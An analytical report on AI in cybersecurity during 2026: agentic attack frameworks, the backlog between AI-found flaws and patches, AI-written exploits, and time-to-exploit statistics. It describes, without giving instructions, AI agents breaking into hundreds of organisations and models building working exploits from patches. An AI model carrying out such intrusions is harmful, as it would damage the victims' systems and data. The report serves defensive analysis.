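By autumn, attackers were using AI agents widely enough for several governments to issue warnings. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen AI-assisted attacks rise markedly since September. Many involved "agentic offensive frameworks", software that lets an AI model carry out an intrusion step by step. Developers wrote these frameworks for red teams, security staff who test a network by attacking it with the owner's permission. The NCSC attributed the attacks' low cost to the wide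 availability of the frameworks, "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers sell unauthorised access to AI models that companies run on their own servers.

ARTEX, an open-source program, is the framework getting the most attention. The FBI said in a November alert, reproduced in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026), that criminals had been using ARTEX since at least August. In some cases attackers went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. Attacks on South Korean financial institutions exposed the personal data of about 67,000 people. The developer withdrew ARTEX from the code-sharing site GitHub in October, but copies, modified versions and a commercial edition remained available.

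On 5 December the FBI issued a broader warning, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026). It uses "super intelligence" to mean AI because a Trump administration executive order requires the term, according to Skinner (2026) in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*. The FBI said attackers around the world had been using AI in campaigns against several critical infrastructure sectors, including government and law enforcement, since at least October. The same week, the US cybersecurity agency CISA said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools.

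These warnings are good evidence that attackers use AI, but they don't show how many attacks AI has caused. The FBI gave no count of incidents, and terms like "numerous" and "a marked rise" can't be compared with earlier years. An attacker who used ARTEX in October might have broken into the same network by hand, only more slowly. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) notes that people still choose the targets and supervise the attacks.

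The available counts are of copies of a program, not attackers. ThreatRoundup relays a count of 8,427 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet between 1 June and 24 November, but researchers and security teams run ARTEX too. Of those panels, 90% first appeared after the developer withdrew the program, which suggests that withdrawing a tool after its release has little effect.

Reported attacks also overrepresent tools that are easy to detect. The FBI tells organisations to look for bursts of traffic, accounts created within seconds, and the word "artex" in the name a program gives when it connects to a website. The NCSC calls such tools noisy and easy to detect. Investigators are therefore more likely to notice careless users of well-known frameworks than attackers who rename their tools or work slowly. An organisation that has just read a warning about ARTEX is also more likely to look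 for it and report it.

The attacks also do not show that defenders' head start in finding new flaws is over. The NCSC said attackers were not exploiting new kinds of weakness, and that standard security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. Its examples are a forgotten key and an unprotected interface, either of which an agent can find in minutes. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that in early November experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the surge in discovered flaws.

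The timing supports this reading, because the rise began in September, about two months before Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out. Attackers therefore used weaker open models or resold access to closed ones. Restricting the strongest discovery models does little to protect an organisation whose weaknesses those tools can already find.

### Finding more flaws than anyone can fix

A more basic objection to staged access is that defenders use the head start to find flaws they have no time to fix. Anthropic acknowledged in May that progress was now limited by checking, reporting and patching flaws, no longer by finding them. Some open-source maintainers asked it to slow down its reports, and by late May developers had patched only about one in seven of the serious flaws it had reported. In the example at the start of this section, defenders find 713 of 1,000 flaws in six months. If they fixed only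 one in seven of those, 898 would remain for attackers.

*The Oracle's Gambit* also supports the objection. Of the five abilities Landolt and colleagues varied, the speed of writing and testing patches had the most effect on attackers' success and defenders' losses. A model that mainly improves discovery therefore speeds up a step that was not holding defenders back.

Anthropic replies that the one-in-seven figure dates from early in the 90 days developers had to respond, and that open-source projects are unusually slow to patch. They depend on volunteers who receive reports from strangers, while a company can fix its own code as soon as it finds a flaw. In three weeks, business customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's code-scanning tool, patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Palo Alto Networks put over five times as many patches as usual into one release, and Oracle was finding and fixing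 flaws several times faster than before.

These examples show that companies can repair flaws quickly, but are weaker evidence for restricting the strongest models. The 2,100 patches came from Claude Opus 4.7, which was already on general sale, so attackers could use it too. The figure also doesn't show how many of the flaws were serious. Mozilla is a better example for Anthropic because it had fixed the 271 Firefox flaws that Mythos Preview found by the time that model's successors went on general sale.

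Whether defenders' head start is long enough depends on how early in it developers learn of a flaw. Anthropic reported that a serious bug found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. Landolt and colleagues allow another nine weeks for installation, for a total of eleven. If attackers catch up after four months, developers need to hear about a flaw within the first six weeks for every machine to have the patch in time. If attackers take seven months, the deadline is the nineteenth week. Both deadlines are probably too late, because the two-week average presumably covers only bugs that already had a patch, and the slowest repairs were still unfinished.

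Defenders can also use the time for measures that don't depend on patches. Anthropic recommends safer default settings, multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password) and thorough logs. These can stop or expose an attacker who exploits an unpatched flaw, and organisations can adopt them without access to Mythos Preview or any other restricted model.

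## From report to patch

A flaw that defenders have found stays open to attack until its developer releases a patch. Before then, someone has to prove that the flaw is real, rate its severity, check that nobody has already reported it, and tell the software's maintainers. The maintainers then write, review and test a fix and release a new version. People still do most of this work.

Anthropic's record of the flaws its models have found in open-source software is the best public evidence of how fast flaws move from report to patch, because it counts findings at each stage. Anthropic (2026) publishes the totals on a dashboard and lists each finding in a ledger. When the dashboard went online in May, it showed 1,596 flaws reported to maintainers and 97 patched, according to a post by Coopersmith (2026) on a security mailing list.

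| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws found by the models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after a check | 467 | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without a check | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| All reports to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
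| Patched | 97 | 629 |

### Checking what the models find

Six security firms do most of the checking. They try to reproduce each candidate flaw, decide whether it is real and how severe it is, and write the report that goes to the maintainers. Between May and November they checked about 27 candidates a day, while the models added about 91. By 2 November, about 28,400 candidates had been neither checked nor reported to a maintainer, and at 27 a day the firms would need almost three years to check them. Up to 4,147 confirmed flaws were also waiting to be reported, although some of those were already known or weren't worth fixing.

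Severity ratings matter because they decide which flaws maintainers look at first. Firms checked 1,868 findings in the ledger and gave the same rating as Claude, on a four-level scale, 88% of the time. When Claude had rated a flaw high or critical, the firms also put it in one of those two levels 96% of the time, up from 62.4% in a sample from May. Much of that increase probably comes from selection, because the later figure covers only findings that Anthropic had entered in its ledger, and Anthropic gives priority to serious ones.

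Maintainers were less likely to accept Claude's severity ratings. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, written for VulnCheck, Garrity (2026) compared the findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated. Claude had put 91.5% of them in the top two severity levels, while maintainers had put 51.3% there. Anthropic attributes the gap to projects having their own rules for rating flaws, which Claude doesn't know.

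Anthropic also sent maintainers many duplicate reports. Its *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the number of reports fell between October and November because the company stopped counting the many that repeated its own earlier findings. This is why duplicates jumped from two to more than 1,600, an increase that VulnCheck attributed to delay. A "duplicate" in the ledger is a flaw that Anthropic listed twice, so the number doesn't show how often other people find the same flaws. Delay does waste some work, however. Garrity counted 18 flaws that developers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

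In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) introduced OSS Scanner, which gets around the shortage of human reviewers by sending the models' findings, without human review, to projects that sign up. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) recommends the service only to projects that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. The unreviewed reports have no 90-day deadline unless Anthropic later validates them.

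Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers*, reports on an early test in which professional testers checked 97 of the scanner's high and critical findings in 48 projects. Of these, 85 met Anthropic's standard for disclosure, 11 were real but repeated a known issue or another finding, and one was wrong. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation said Anthropic's reports, including raw model output, were as good as human reports and sometimes better. An attached exploit helps most, because an engineer can run it to see at once whether the flaw is real.

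### Seven maintainers, ten reports a day

Much work remains after a vulnerability report reaches curl, a download tool built into a vast number of programs and devices. In *From suspicion to published curl CVE*, lead developer Daniel Stenberg (2025) described a team of seven experienced maintainers who handled three or four reports a week. Several of them assessed each report, which took hours to days. Most reports turned out not to describe a security problem. For the few that did, the team and the reporter agreed on a severity and worked out a first patch.

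By October 2026, about ten reports were arriving each day, roughly twenty times as many as a year before, according to Stenberg's newsletter *Daniel's week* (24 October 2026).

On 5 November OSS Scanner sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email (Stenberg 2026, *curl on OSS-Scanner*). By 14 November the maintainers had confirmed five and classed almost all the others as ordinary bugs, according to that day's issue of *Daniel's week*. That is a much worse result than 85 out of 97, but the testers had looked only at findings rated high or critical, whereas the scanner had rated 44 of curl's 45 as low and the other as medium.

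Whether a low-severity bug counts as a vulnerability depends on how people use the software. Stenberg complains that AI models try strange combinations of curl's options until something unexpected happens, though hardly any real program would use those combinations. The maintainers can't reject every low-severity report, because the CVE system has an appeals process, and if curl refuses to give a genuine vulnerability a CVE number, someone else will.

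After fixing the current version, maintainers may also have to fix older ones. In one week in August, Stenberg and a colleague copied fixes into three older versions of curl that paying customers still use, according to the 23 August issue of *Daniel's week*. The three versions needed 93 fixes in total.

Maintainers can still move quickly when a flaw is serious. After receiving a report of a high-severity flaw, only its third since 2021, curl brought its next release forward by a few weeks (Stenberg, 2026, *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*). Anthropic had found the flaw. The release went out on 14 October. By the previous week, it was due to fix 24 vulnerabilities, a record for the project.

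### Closing the inbox

Some maintainers have responded to the volume of reports by limiting what they accept. In May, several asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. The share of Anthropic's reports that maintainers had acknowledged fell from 91% in May to 71% in November, and the company says this reflects the number of reports maintainers are getting from everyone.

curl stopped taking vulnerability reports altogether from 1 July to 3 August. In *curl summer of bliss*, Stenberg (2026) gave exhaustion as the reason, after about four months of heavy pressure, and moved the next release back two weeks to 2 September. Customers with paid support contracts kept their normal service. Anyone else who found a flaw on 1 July had to wait 33 days to report it and 63 days for the next scheduled release. Attackers who found the same flaw could use it throughout. Under the 30-day deadline that Anthropic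 will apply to serious flaws from January 2027, a pause like this would outlast the whole time allowed for a fix.

The pause brought relief in August, when few reports came in, but the flood returned by October. Since 26 October, curl has required people to report low- and medium-severity flaws publicly on GitHub and has kept only high and critical ones private. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) hopes outsiders will help assess the reports and check the fixes. Over 90% of submissions in recent years fell below the "high" threshold, so most of the project's flaws now become public before a patch exists. Stenberg admits that this gives attackers a slightly longer window, but accepts the risk because flaws at those levels are "not terrible".

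Handling reports in public does not reduce the hours each one takes, as Stenberg acknowledges, and the project gains only if volunteers share the work. Within three weeks of the change, curl had received more than 50 public reports.

### Nearly four years of open reports

Anthropic's dashboard gives a rough idea of the same imbalance across 680 projects. In the 164 days from 22 May to 2 November, Anthropic reported 3,491 more flaws and maintainers patched 532 more:

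reports: 3,491 ÷ 164 ≈ 21 a day

patches: 532 ÷ 164 ≈ 3 a day

That left 4,458 reports without a known patch. If Anthropic reported nothing else, maintainers patching at the same pace would need about 1,370 days, or nearly four years, to clear them.

The estimate is probably too pessimistic, mainly because so many of the reports were new. In early September, by Garrity's count, the ledger listed 2,298 flaws as reported. Anthropic therefore sent at least 2,789 of the 5,087 reports, more than half, in the last ten weeks of the period, and many of those were still within their 90 days. Even if all 629 patches were for the older reports, only about 27% of those reports had led to a patch.

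Patching did not speed up along with reporting. Anthropic made about seven reports a day before September and more than forty a day after, while maintainers released between three and four patches a day in both periods. This may be because the later reports were too new to have patches, or because maintainers were already working as fast as they could. Figures from the end of January 2027, when every report in the November total will be at least 90 days old, should help tell which.

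Some reports will never get a patch because they don't describe a vulnerability. Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 went out without a firm checking them. If only one in nine of those were real, as at curl so far, about 1,600 real flaws would remain open, which would take sixteen months to patch. One in nine is probably too low for the ledger as a whole, since curl's batch consisted almost entirely of findings that the scanner had rated low.

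Anthropic also misses some fixes because maintainers sometimes repair a flaw without announcing it, and Anthropic must then use Claude to search the code for the change. The dashboard leaves out everything that Glasswing partners repair in their own software. By May, one partner, the network company Cloudflare, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them in the top two levels. The partners' total number of fixes isn't public, though some individual figures are, such as Mozilla's 271 repairs in Firefox.

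None of these caveats makes up for the difference in speed. Reports arrived more than six times as fast as patches, and the dashboard counts a patch once the developer releases it, whether or not users have installed it.

### 217 fixes or 629

In November VulnCheck published a much harsher account of the same record. It counted 217 of 37,966 findings marked as fixed, or 0.6%, and called this "a staggering failure". It also noted that the ledger had gained nearly 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes since September.

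Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, a German article that checks VulnCheck's numbers against the dashboard, replies that they are accurate but that VulnCheck misreads them. The dashboard counts 629 flaws that maintainers have patched, and the 217 are only those whose entry in the ledger has the status "fixed". Cornelißen also points out that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and ends its article by advertising its products. (Cornelißen runs an AI-assisted search for flaws too, on a much smaller scale.)

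The gap between 217 and 629 probably has at least two causes. One is that Anthropic names the project a flaw belongs to only when the disclosure window closes, which under its May policy was about 45 days after a patch, so a recently patched flaw may still have the status "disclosed". This delay probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because the dashboard already counted 421 patched flaws in early September, and all of those should have passed the 45 days by 2 November. The rest is probably due to poor record-keeping. Anthropic updates the ledger in occasional large batches, and Garrity found inconsistencies between Anthropic's separate lists of advisories.

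The better estimate of how many flaws maintainers have fixed is therefore 629, while 217 is closer to the number that outsiders can look up. VulnCheck's own research supports the larger figure. Using public records, it traced 442 CVEs to Anthropic's work, about twice the number of fixes in the ledger. As far as VulnCheck could tell, attackers had used only two of them.

The patch rate depends even more on the total used than on the number of fixes. Maintainers had patched 12% of the flaws Anthropic reported to them, which is the fair measure of their work because they had never seen the other 32,900 findings. But users are just as exposed to a flaw waiting in Anthropic's queue as to one waiting in a maintainer's. Of all the findings, 1.7% had a patch. Those findings include an unknown number of false alarms, so the share of real flaws with a patch is somewhat higher.

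By contrast, Cornelißen's own project reported 120 findings in 15 open-source projects, and the maintainers have fixed 80% of them. Cornelißen credits the checking, since every finding must pass a second test and come with reproducible evidence before a maintainer sees it. These checks limit the number of reports, and most maintainers could handle their share of 120 reports across 15 projects anyway.

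### Patches written by AI

AI can also write fixes, which would speed up patching if writing them were the slow part. In the August 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, the competitors' systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in real programs, and patched 43 of them. But planted flaws are more clear-cut than natural ones, and a maintainer might still reject a patch that passes a contest's tests.

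By 2026 AI-written patches were in regular use. OSS Scanner includes a suggested patch with many of its reports, and Claude Security's customers used Claude for their 2,100 patches. Those customers could approve fixes themselves, whereas an open-source maintainer has to review a stranger's change that will end up in other people's products.

The most useful measure would be a merge rate, the share of proposed patches that maintainers accept into their code. Few developers publish such figures, as Lbath and colleagues noted, and Anthropic's dashboard counts a patch no matter who wrote it. The evidence from curl is anecdotal. Stenberg reported a steep rise in AI-assisted code changes in the autumn and called their quality uneven. Some contributors sent long AI-written explanations of changes that he suspected they didn't understand. curl now limits each contributor to two open proposed changes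 at a time, whether or not they use AI.

Even good patches need careful review, because attackers and researchers study them. Stenberg says that whenever curl announces a set of fixes, an "army of AI-using researchers" searches them for omissions and similar mistakes in nearby code. A hurried fix can therefore lead to a new round of reports.

Writing patches faster can achieve only a little by itself. Suppose, with invented figures, that a fix takes ten hours of a maintainer's time: two to confirm the flaw, three to write the patch, three to review and test it, and two to prepare the advisory and the release. If AI writes a good patch instantly, each fix takes seven hours, and the maintainer can complete 43% more of them. Maintainers would have to patch flaws more than six times as fast to keep up with the rate at which Anthropic has been reporting them.

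### When a backlog stops growing

Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, describes repair as a queue. In each period a reports that need a fix join the queue, and developers can complete at most μ fixes. The backlog B changes by

dB/dt = a − min(B, μ)

The backlog is stable in the long run only if the average of a is smaller than the average of μ. With h for the yearly chance that someone finds a given hidden flaw and U for the number of hidden flaws, as in the stock equation, the arrivals are

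a = θ × k × h × U

where k is the factor by which AI speeds up discovery and θ is the share of findings that are real and worth fixing. The backlog starts to grow once k exceeds μ ÷ (θ × h × U).

In the earlier example, software has 400 hidden flaws and gains 100 new ones a year, and h is 0.25. If 60% of findings need a fix, 60 a year join the queue. A team that can fix 120 a year copes easily until discovery becomes twice as fast. If discovery becomes ten times as fast, the backlog rises to about 139 flaws after ten or eleven months. Fewer old flaws then remain to be found, so arrivals fall back towards 60 a year and the team catches up, but only after 3.6 years. At that speed of discovery, a team that can fix 240 a year has a backlog of at most 65 and clears it in just over a year.

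Doubling the team's speed cuts the wait by more than two thirds because the team can reduce the backlog only with the capacity left after handling new reports. If AI also makes programmers write ten times as many flaws, 600 a year need fixing in the long run, and the team never catches up at either speed.

Faghani also simulated what happens when a company falls behind. Each run covered a network of 260 computer systems over 70 time steps. New flaws appeared, AI sped up their discovery, and each system's staff fixed as many as they could. Unfixed flaws made a system easier to break into, and a compromised system could infect those connected to it. Faghani varied k from 1 to 10 and tried three kinds of network.

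Faghani compared defences on a network with a few highly connected hubs, with k set to 8. One defence doubled the speed of repair. Another, segmentation, put barriers between systems, making attacks 60% less likely to spread along any given connection. The table gives averages over 32 runs.

| Defence | Unfixed flaws per system | Share of network compromised, weighted by importance | Largest compromised group | Time steps until 20% compromised |
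|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair twice as fast | 0.33 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 2.4 |
| Segmentation | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 1.8 |
| Both | 0.34 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 2.4 |

(The column for the largest compromised group gives a quantity that Faghani calls LCC, presumably the share of systems in the largest connected cluster of compromised ones. With no extra defence it was 0.84.)

In the paper's results, faster repair did better than segmentation on all four measures, by more than the margins of error. It reduced the largest compromised group by 30%, compared with 6% for segmentation. Adding segmentation to faster repair helped slightly on two measures and made no clear difference to the others. The abstract, however, claims that segmentation can limit the spread of an attack more than faster repair can in networks with hubs.

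The table is also weak evidence for the opposite claim. Faghani chose the strength of each defence, and doubling repair speed may cost a company far more than cutting connections by 60%. All the parameters are invented, as the paper says. In its formula for the spread of an attack, compromised systems never recover, so barriers can only delay an infection. That may be why segmentation did so little. With either defence, attackers held a fifth of the network within the first three of the 70 steps.

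The queue model also leaves out much of what overwhelmed curl, because false alarms take up no time in Faghani's equations. Curl's maintainers had to examine 45 claimed vulnerabilities to find five real ones. If each examination takes half as long as a repair, examining all 45 and repairing the five takes as much time as 27.5 repairs, more than five times the work the model would count.

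## From patch to attack

A patch protects the machines that install it but endangers the rest, because developers can't give customers a fix without also revealing it to attackers. An attacker who compares the old and new versions of the program can see where the flaw was. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* that this works even when the source code is secret, because attackers can compare the compiled programs.

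The comparison used to take skilled people a long time, which gave users time to install the patch. The WannaCry worm of 2017 struck 59 days after Microsoft patched the flaw it used. In 2023, a public exploit for Citrix Bleed, a flaw in network equipment, took about two weeks to appear. Xiao and colleagues also cite a 2020 analysis by Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, in which 16 of 25 n-days took a month or more to exploit.

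With open-source software, attackers can start working from a fix before users can install it. Mozilla's developers put a Firefox fix into the public source code first and ship it in a later release. For the 18 fixes that Xiao and colleagues studied, the median gap between those two steps was 19 days. Mozilla has since moved Firefox's small updates from a monthly schedule to a roughly weekly one.

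### A mean of minus seven days

Mandiant publishes the best-known measure of the time from patch to attack, the mean time-to-exploit. SC Media's *Threat actors exploit zero days within 5 days, says Google’s Mandiant* gives 63 days for 2018–19, 32 days for 2021–22 and five days for 2023. Suzu Labs' *Mean Time to Exploit Has Gone Negative. Security Strategy Has to Change* (2026) reports that the mean fell below zero in 2024. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) estimates it at minus seven days for 2025.

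Suzu Labs, a security company, concludes that the time defenders have for patching has "inverted". That is too strong, because the mean combines two groups of flaws that have little to do with each other. In 2023 Mandiant tracked 138 newly disclosed flaws that attackers used. According to matthewnichols (2024), in *Analysis of 2023 Time-to-Exploit Trends*, a post on Google's security forum, attackers used 97 of them as zero-days and 41 as n-days. The mean is

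mean time-to-exploit = (1 − z) × n − z × e

where z is the share of zero-days, n is the average number of days from patch to first attack for the n-days, and e is the average number of days by which attackers beat the patch for the zero-days. Suppose, with invented figures, that n is 50 and e is 20. With 70% zero-days, as in 2023, the mean is 15 − 14, or plus one day. If the zero-day share rises to 80%, the mean is 10 − 16, or minus six. It has dropped by a week although no attacker has become any faster.

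In 2023, Mandiant found that zero-days made up a larger share of exploited vulnerabilities and that attackers exploited n-days sooner, according to Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines*. Installing a patch on the first day does nothing about attacks that came before it, so an organisation deciding how quickly to install patches needs to know how soon after a patch's release attacks begin. A mean time to exploit of minus seven days is of very little help in estimating that delay.

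The dates are also rough. Companies often don't disclose when an attack began, or give only the month or quarter, as CPO Magazine's *Mandiant* notes, so Mandiant regards its figures as conservative. The first attacks probably came earlier than recorded. But the figure for a recent year can't yet include flaws that attackers will first use two or three years after publication, so I expect the latest values to rise somewhat.

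Most of the fall came before AI could have caused it. The mean fell by 70 days between 2018–19 and 2025, and 58 days of that fall had happened by the end of 2023. Chauvin describes AI exploit-writing as nascent at the beginning of 2026, so the whole series predates the change. Kutscher likewise does not consider 2025 the year breaches became the direct result of AI, and attributes the vast majority of successful intrusions to ordinary human and organisational failures. Any effect of AI exploit-writing would therefore have to appear in data from 2026 onwards.

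### Exploits within a day

The best historical baseline comes from RAND's study of the secretive group BUSBY, whose researchers took a median of 22 days to build an exploit. Xiao and colleagues measured how long AI models take to build one from a patch. They used patches for Firefox's JavaScript engine, whose source code is public, and the Windows kernel, whose source code isn't. The models had no internet access, and their safeguards were off. A model first had to trigger the flaw by crashing the old version but not the patched one. It then had to turn that crash into a working exploit.

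| Claude Mythos Preview's results | Firefox JavaScript engine | Windows kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Patches tested | 18 | 21 |
| Flaws triggered | 14, in about 3 hours | 18, within 6 hours |
| Working exploits | 8, in about 12 hours | 8, for $15,700 |

The first Firefox exploit took just under an hour to produce. An attacker who started when Mozilla published the fix would have had the exploit 18 days before users could install the corrected browser.

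Anthropic's public models did much worse at the last step. Claude Opus 4.8 triggered 11 of the Firefox flaws but wrote only two exploits, and Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 wrote one each. None of them wrote a Windows exploit. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas et al., 2026) gives Mythos Preview's skill at this step as one of the main reasons Anthropic limited the model to selected partners.

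These times are close to a best case for the attacker. Each model had three attempts per flaw, and only the fastest success counted. The flaws appear to have been timed in parallel, so the twelve hours is how long the slowest of the eight exploits took. More than half of the patches in Xiao and colleagues' own tests yielded no exploit, although they write that one person can now turn a month of patches into exploits in "a single afternoon".

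The exploits were also only parts of an attack. The Firefox exploits worked against the JavaScript engine alone, without the rest of the browser and its defences. The Windows flaws are useful only to someone who can already run a program on the machine. BUSBY's exploits had to be good enough to sell, so the 22 days produced more finished exploits. Even allowing generously for that difference, the work has shrunk from weeks to hours, and the Windows exploits cost about $2,000 each.

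Cheap exploits also undermine a common way of deciding which patches to install first. Microsoft rates how likely attackers are to exploit each flaw, and it had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws "less likely" or "unlikely". Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those 14 and wrote a full exploit for one rated "unlikely". Xiao and colleagues point out that the ratings reflect what human researchers find difficult.

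### PaperCut: four days old, four hours' work

An attack on users of PaperCut, a program that organisations use to manage printing, gives the same picture outside the laboratory. GreyNoise (2026), a company that watches attackers through a network of internet sensors, reconstructed it almost minute by minute. (Times are UTC.)

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 August | PaperCut publishes its security advisory |
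| 31 August, 14:44 | The attacker downloads the advisory and the versions from before and after the patch |
| 31 August, 15:18 | First list of possible targets |
| 31 August, 18:39 | First break-in at a real organisation, in Australia |
| 31 August, 21:00 | Full control of that organisation's Windows network |
| 1 September, 08:30 | Mass campaign begins |
| 2 September, 15:45 | Last recorded break-in |

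The attacker, probably a Russian speaker, used OpenAI's Codex software to control hundreds of AI agents that ran on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. When the campaign began, the agents broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds and 78 in the first hour. GreyNoise identified 395 victim organisations in 48 countries.

By the usual measure the time-to-exploit was four days, but the attacker took just under four hours to go from an empty folder to the first break-in and spent the rest of the time on something else. An attacker who had started on 27 August could probably have broken into the first victim's systems that evening, so customers were lucky to have four days. Those who patched over the weekend of 29 and 30 August escaped this attacker, but the following weekend was too late.

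The campaign was less successful after the break-ins. The attacker gained full control of the network at only 12 organisations. Cloudflare's web firewall, which filters traffic before it reaches a server, stopped at least one attempt. GreyNoise also saw delays of several days between a break-in and the next step, which it attributes to the attacker not acting.

### PHP: attacks before the patch

Whether the PHP2Shell flaws had a negative time-to-exploit depends on what counts as an attack. Poireault (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure*, reports that the first known attempt, on 17 October, reached a decoy machine that Amazon runs to record attacks (a honeypot). The attempt came through an anonymising network, and Amazon doesn't know how the attacker learned of the flaws.

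On 20 October a Hacker News forum user leaked some details. Several different exploits reached Amazon's decoys about twelve hours before the scheduled release. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, described thousands of attempts in the ten hours before publication, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it, hundreds of thousands within two hours, and then millions.

Hardly any of the attempts worked at first. *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that German, Dutch and Japanese officials had seen no successful break-in by 22 October, and that Germany's cybersecurity agency called the PHP2Shell flaws harder to exploit than expected. Amazon could not tell whether the attempts made before the patch would have succeeded against real systems. GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) dates the first success against the company's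 own sensors to 28 October. By that evening GreyNoise had recorded 209,276 attempts and two successes, both from the same address. The same day, Corvin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* that attackers had compromised 24 firewalls in four countries.

The time-to-exploit was therefore minus four days if measured to the first attempt Amazon saw, and plus seven if measured to the first success GreyNoise saw. Most databases of exploited flaws would record the earlier date. The later one was more useful to the owner of a PHP server, because a patch installed within that week would still have been in time to stop nearly all attackers. The owner had that week because these particular flaws were hard to exploit, and such delays will become rarer as models get better at writing exploits.

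### The share of flaws that attackers use

Both cases are famous because they are unusual. Attackers never use most published flaws, and if easier exploit writing had changed that, the share they use should be rising.

Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, found the opposite for the first half of 2026. VulnCheck saw first evidence of attacks on 495 flaws, equal to 1.4% of the number of CVEs published in that period. This was down from 1.9% in the first half of 2025 and a peak of 2.7% in the second half of 2023. The number of exploited flaws grew by 10% on the previous six months, but the number of CVEs grew by 45%. VulnCheck's totals imply about 430 newly exploited flaws in the first half of 2025, so the increase over a year was around 14%. In May, Condon (2026), in *Quantifying 2026 Routinely Targeted Vulnerabilities (So Far)*, had put the year's increase at 59%. That larger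 increase either faded by June or came from a different way of counting.

The speed of attack changed in ways that are hard to reconcile:

- Attackers had used 23.4% of the exploited flaws on or before the day of publication, down from 28.9% in 2025 and about the same as in 2024.
- About 200 of the flaws published in the half-year came under attack within 31 days, against 194 and 196 in the comparable periods of the two years before.
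- The median time from publication to first evidence of an attack fell from 120 days to 80.

If the number of quick attacks stayed flat, the shorter median must come mostly from flaws that attackers took longer to exploit. Attackers may be getting to those flaws sooner, or VulnCheck may have added fewer very old flaws to its list than in 2025.

An 80-day median and a mean of minus seven days can both be right. Garrity's figure covers every flaw newly seen under attack, including some published years ago, while Mandiant's 2023 analysis, at least, counted only flaws disclosed in the year under study. Neither figure predicts when a particular flaw will be attacked.

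The share of flaws that are exploited depends heavily on who is counting. For the same six months in which VulnCheck found 495 exploited flaws, Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) counts 239, and gives 82 for the list kept by the US agency CISA. Another security company, Rapid7, counted attacks on 146 newly disclosed severe flaws in 2025, up from 71 in 2024, in its *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report*. In August Rapid7 (2026) announced that "newly exploited vulnerabilities" had risen from 8% to 40% in the second quarter of 2026. That can't be a share of all published flaws, because every other count puts that share below 3%. It may be the share of exploited flaws that were new, in which case attackers were turning to new flaws faster but not necessarily using more of them.

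In *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era*, published on 30 September 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group concluded that AI is measurably changing the pace of discovery and exploitation, and the types of flaws people find. This fits the shorter median in VulnCheck's data better than it fits the flat number of attacks in the first month. Lbath and colleagues, however, found no noticeable change in the speed of attack in their survey.

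Flaws found by AI have so far been no more dangerous than others. Garrity checked 1,061 of them against VulnCheck's list and found that attackers had used 14, or 1.3%. But these are all reported flaws, mostly from defenders. If an attacker found a flaw with AI and kept it secret, it would not be credited to AI in any public record.

On the available evidence, the share of published flaws under attack had fallen by mid-2026, while the number under attack had risen modestly. Much of the fall in share came from the sharp increase in new CVEs, and it will partly reverse because attackers often take months to get to a flaw. The figures also include only three weeks in which the public could use a model of Mythos Preview's class, and then only with safeguards. Comparable open-weight models were released in November.

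### Whether attackers were short of time

Chauvin expects attackers to use a larger share of flaws. In 2025, CISA added about 240 flaws to its list of those known to be exploited, while about 4,000 were rated "critical", roughly 17 times as many. He attributes most of the gap to attackers' lack of time, and predicts that once AI writes the exploits, attackers will use every flaw they can.

The ratio of 240 to 4,000, or 6%, is only a rough guide. CISA's list includes flaws from earlier years and flaws with lower ratings, and it leaves out many that attackers have used, as Flashpoint's and VulnCheck's longer lists show. But on every count, attackers exploit fewer flaws than are rated critical, and writing exploits for the rest has become cheaper. Anthropic's Windows test cost about $750 per patch, including the failures. If the same cost and success rate held for all 4,000 critical flaws, which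 is a big assumption, about $3 million would produce around 1,500 working exploits. Many governments and some criminal groups could afford that.

It is less clear whether attackers would use these exploits, because they already ignored most of the free ones. VulnCheck (2026) tracked exploit code for 10,480 of the flaws published in 2025. Of the 884 flaws newly seen under attack that year, about 420 (47.7%) had 2025 CVE numbers. Much of the growth in exploit code was AI-generated, and some of it didn't work. But even if only one in ten of the 10,480 flaws had a working exploit, attackers used fewer than half of those exploits. Flashpoint found a similar pattern in early 2026, with public or functional exploit code for about 4,100 of 21,667 flaws (19%) and attacks on 239.

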